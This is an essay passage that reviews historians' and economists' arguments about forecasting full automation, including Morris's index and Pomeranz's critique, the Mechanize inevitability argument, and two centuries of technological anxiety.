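Morris's index adds up scores for energy use per person, the size of the largest city, information technology and the capacity to make war. Today's Western level counts as 250 points on each of the four, or 1,000 in total. Morris projects a score of 5,000 by 2100, with cities of 140 million people and robots that fight wars, unless climate change sets off famine, migration and perhaps nuclear war first.

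The projected rise from 1,000 to 5,000 points in a century is less dramatic than it sounds. It requires growth of 1.6% a year, slightly faster than the Western score's average of about 1.4% a year since 1771, when it stood at 43. Growth at that rate does not imply a singularity. Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, notes that Morris relies heavily on Kurzweil for the idea that biology and technology will merge. Morris's forecast therefore adds little independent support to Kurzweil's, and it gives no date for complete automation.

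Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China who later became president of the American Historical Association, objects that one scale can't cover 15,000 years. Because 250 points for war represents a modern nuclear arsenal, everything that Western armies gained between 3000 BCE and Napoleon's time is worth only about half a point. A 6% difference in energy use between West and East in 1800 is worth more than four times as much. Energy accounts for 75% to 90% of most scores before the Industrial Revolution, so for nearly all of history the index mainly measures how much fuel people burned. (Henry Adams, an earlier historian who tried forecasting, had extrapolated from coal production.)

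Pomeranz prefers separate indices for shorter periods in which conditions were broadly similar. The same objection applies to curves fitted to gross world product. Output in 10,000 BCE was mostly food and now includes software and heart surgery, so even accurate figures for the two dates can measure different things.

Morris, quoted in Aspenia Online, answers the complaint that history is too short to show patterns by saying that archaeology, genetics and linguistics extend the record from two hundred generations to five hundred. But a longer record doesn't always contain more cases of what one wants to predict. Morris argues that societies hit a "hard ceiling" at around 43 points and decline unless they find a way through. Only Rome in the first century and Song China in the eleventh reached it before the eighteenth century, and both declined. Fossil fuels later made the one breakthrough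 possible, which leaves three cases, very little to base a forecast on.

Morris also gives accidents and individuals almost no role before the nuclear age, and sums up his view as "Maps, not chaps". Pomeranz replies that Morris's own account includes events that depended on chance. Morris thinks Europe benefited when Russian and Chinese armies subdued the nomads of the steppe, but some of those campaigns could easily have gone the other way. *The West and the East* (2013), another discussion of Morris, suggests that historians such as Pomeranz care about contingency because they want to explain shifts over 50 or 100 years. Both sides could be right about the timescales they study. An accident might delay industrialisation by a century without preventing it, which hardly matters in a history of 15,000 years but would make a forecast of automation by 2047 badly wrong.

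Pomeranz's remaining objection is about adoption. He saw no sign that people in poor villages outside Mogadishu, or their children, would participate fully in Kurzweil's merger of people and machines. He also expected nearly all of the next half-century's population growth to be in or near the tropics. Machines might therefore be able to do every job while much of the world went on working as before.

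Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Parry repeats a story that Morris made one historian in Michigan so angry he could barely speak, and Pomeranz lists very negative reviews by the historians Peer Vries and Ricardo Duchesne. But two other historians, Niall Ferguson and David Landes, praised it on the jacket, and Pomeranz thought the narrative was better than the statistics. Pomeranz says the harshest critics attacked Morris for playing down culture, individuals and chance. They objected mainly to his account of the past, so this is weak evidence that historians punish colleagues for making predictions.

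David Christian's big history covers an even longer period, starting with the origin of the universe. Pomeranz places Christian's *Maps of Time* (2004) in a trend towards large-scale comparative history, along with books by Victor Lieberman and Christopher Bayly. Working at that scale doesn't commit anyone to a forecast of automation. Korotayev, who is also a big historian, expects a long slowdown.

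### Does repeated invention make automation inevitable?

Accidents would matter less if somebody were bound to make every important invention sooner or later. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that this is so and that full automation is inevitable. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and two of them also argued that explosive growth is as likely as not. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will eventually reach the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

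Their main evidence is that inventors who have never heard of each other often make the same discovery at nearly the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, cotton clothing, tax officials and professional armies.

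These cases are good evidence that few inventions depend on one person. If Mechanize closed tomorrow, other companies would presumably keep trying to automate the same jobs. But every invention on the list worked, so the list can't show that a machine nobody has yet built is possible. Barnett and colleagues simply assume that machines could in principle perform any task.

Repeated invention also gives little evidence about when a technology will arrive. Hall and Héroult had access to the same chemistry and to newly cheap electricity, so it isn't surprising that they succeeded in the same year. Societies that were isolated from each other could be thousands of years apart in their technology. In 1519 the Spanish had iron and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had neither.

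Inventing something does not guarantee that people will use it, because its usefulness can depend on what else they have. In ancient Mexico people put wheels on small clay figures but not on carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Chinese printers had movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, but they mostly kept carving whole pages in wood, which suited a script with thousands of characters.

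Barnett and colleagues accept that countries can hold some technologies back. They argue that nuclear power declined in the United States because other fuels worked about as well for nearly the same price, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They therefore limit their claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming benefits, and regard nuclear weapons as a better test than nuclear power. Many countries wanted nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, though deterrence is also a kind of use, very different from bombing cities.

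Their rule leaves some choice about automating work. If robot nurses were only slightly cheaper than human nurses, human nurses would be the substitute that works about as well, and a country could keep them at little extra cost. Complete automation requires only that machines cost no more than people, so it could arrive while a country could still keep people in many jobs at little extra cost. The argument is stronger where machines are far cheaper. Barnett and colleagues point out that a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, whereas a human cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room.

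Mechanize ends its argument by inviting software engineers to join the company and "accelerate the inevitable". The company benefits if recruits believe that automation will happen with or without them, because the work then seems to carry less responsibility. That is a reason to check how much the historical examples prove, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Many historians of technology would reject the argument's starting point. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* describes the prevailing view among scholars, which is that society shapes technology and that treating AI as an independent force therefore reverses cause and effect. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, complains that academics use "technodeterminism" as an insult, and thinks that technology plainly shapes societies. Even so, Keller finds almost no argument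 in the Mechanize essay for its further claim that a fully automated world would be good.

### Two centuries of worry about machines

Historians can study the fear of automation more easily than automation itself because the fear has a long record. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace three worries from the Industrial Revolution onwards: that machines will take people's jobs, that they will make life less human, and that technological progress will run out. The article appeared in an economics journal, and Joel Mokyr is a professor of both economics and history.

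Serious thinkers shared the worry about jobs. David Ricardo, a leading economist of his day, announced in 1821 that he had changed his mind and now thought machinery could harm workers as a class. Lasting mass unemployment did not follow. Mokyr and colleagues also think later writers have exaggerated the role of machines in the famous machine-breaking riots. The Luddites of Nottingham cared more about wages and working practices, and in Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. In Yorkshire, though, wool workers clearly did want to slow mechanisation.

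The workers who lost out had good reason to complain. Factories put the handloom weavers out of work quite quickly after 1815. By one estimate, British wages rose by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or under 0.4% a year, which means many people worked all their lives without seeing much benefit.

Mokyr and colleagues explain why the worst fears didn't come true. Early machines could replace only a few human abilities, and they created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, as well as whole industries nobody had foreseen. This explanation gives little reassurance about complete automation, because machines could do the new jobs too. Mokyr and colleagues partly accept this, and find it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different, since machines are learning to reason, read and see.

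They still expect most people to have useful work. They call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. That is strictly correct, but a comparative advantage may not pay enough to live on, as with the horses that tractors replaced.

Mokyr and colleagues also warn that specific predictions about technology or the economy are "almost always imprudent", yet they predict that progress won't run out within a few decades and that long-term mass unemployment is highly unlikely. Predictions that people will go on working attract less attention than predictions that they will stop.

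The economic historian Aaron Benanav tried to explain in New Left Review in 2019 why the idea of a fully automated economy keeps coming back. Writers imagined automatic factories in the 1830s, and similar visions returned in the 1930s, 1950s, 1980s and 2010s. Benanav argues that these visions catch on when jobs are scarce, and that their supporters wrongly blame machines for the shortage. He attributes the shortage in recent decades to slow economic growth.

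The timing fits the 1930s well, but not every case. The American economy was growing by about 4% a year when Herbert Simon and the Triple Revolution committee made their forecasts, and Moravec and Hanson published theirs during the boom of the late 1990s. Moravec started from the price of computers and Hanson from estimates of growth in the distant past, and neither needed a shortage of jobs to arrive at a date. Benanav therefore explains waves of public alarm better than he explains long-run forecasts.

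He also concedes that predictions that have failed before could still come true. Some of his evidence from 2019 is already out of date. He wrote that self-driving cars couldn't operate without human help, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers.

### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini think historians and philosophers should join the debate because it depends on competing ideas about how technology changes. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long term, while weak ones are willing to predict but expect a different result.

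According to Fisher and Severini, each side has to take a position on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle:

- Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we tell?
- How much of the past should a forecaster use, and how far ahead is it reasonable to look?
- Will new ideas appear faster than the bottlenecks that hold progress back? If they do, progress accelerates. If they only keep pace it stays steady, and if they fall behind it stagnates.

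The quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis supports this analysis, since they used much the same milestones and drew different curves through them. Modis's S-curves have also produced wrong forecasts. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

But Fisher and Severini exaggerate how much of the dispute is philosophical. The philosopher John Searle denied that a computer program could truly understand anything. Someone who agrees with him can still expect machines to do every job, because complete automation depends on the quality and cost of the work. Evidence also bears on the question about bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, while the rapid improvement of AI agents at freelance projects is evidence on the other side. People with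 opposite views of history have to account for both trends. Their philosophies matter more where there is little evidence, for example on whether the last few tasks will take ten years to automate or a hundred.

Fisher and Severini's most useful point for historians is that believing something is inevitable can help make it happen. Companies and governments that think somebody will build human-level AI have a strong reason to build it first. Without predicting any dates, historians could compare this with earlier races, such as those to build battleships and the atomic bomb, and find out how often competitors managed to stop or slow down.
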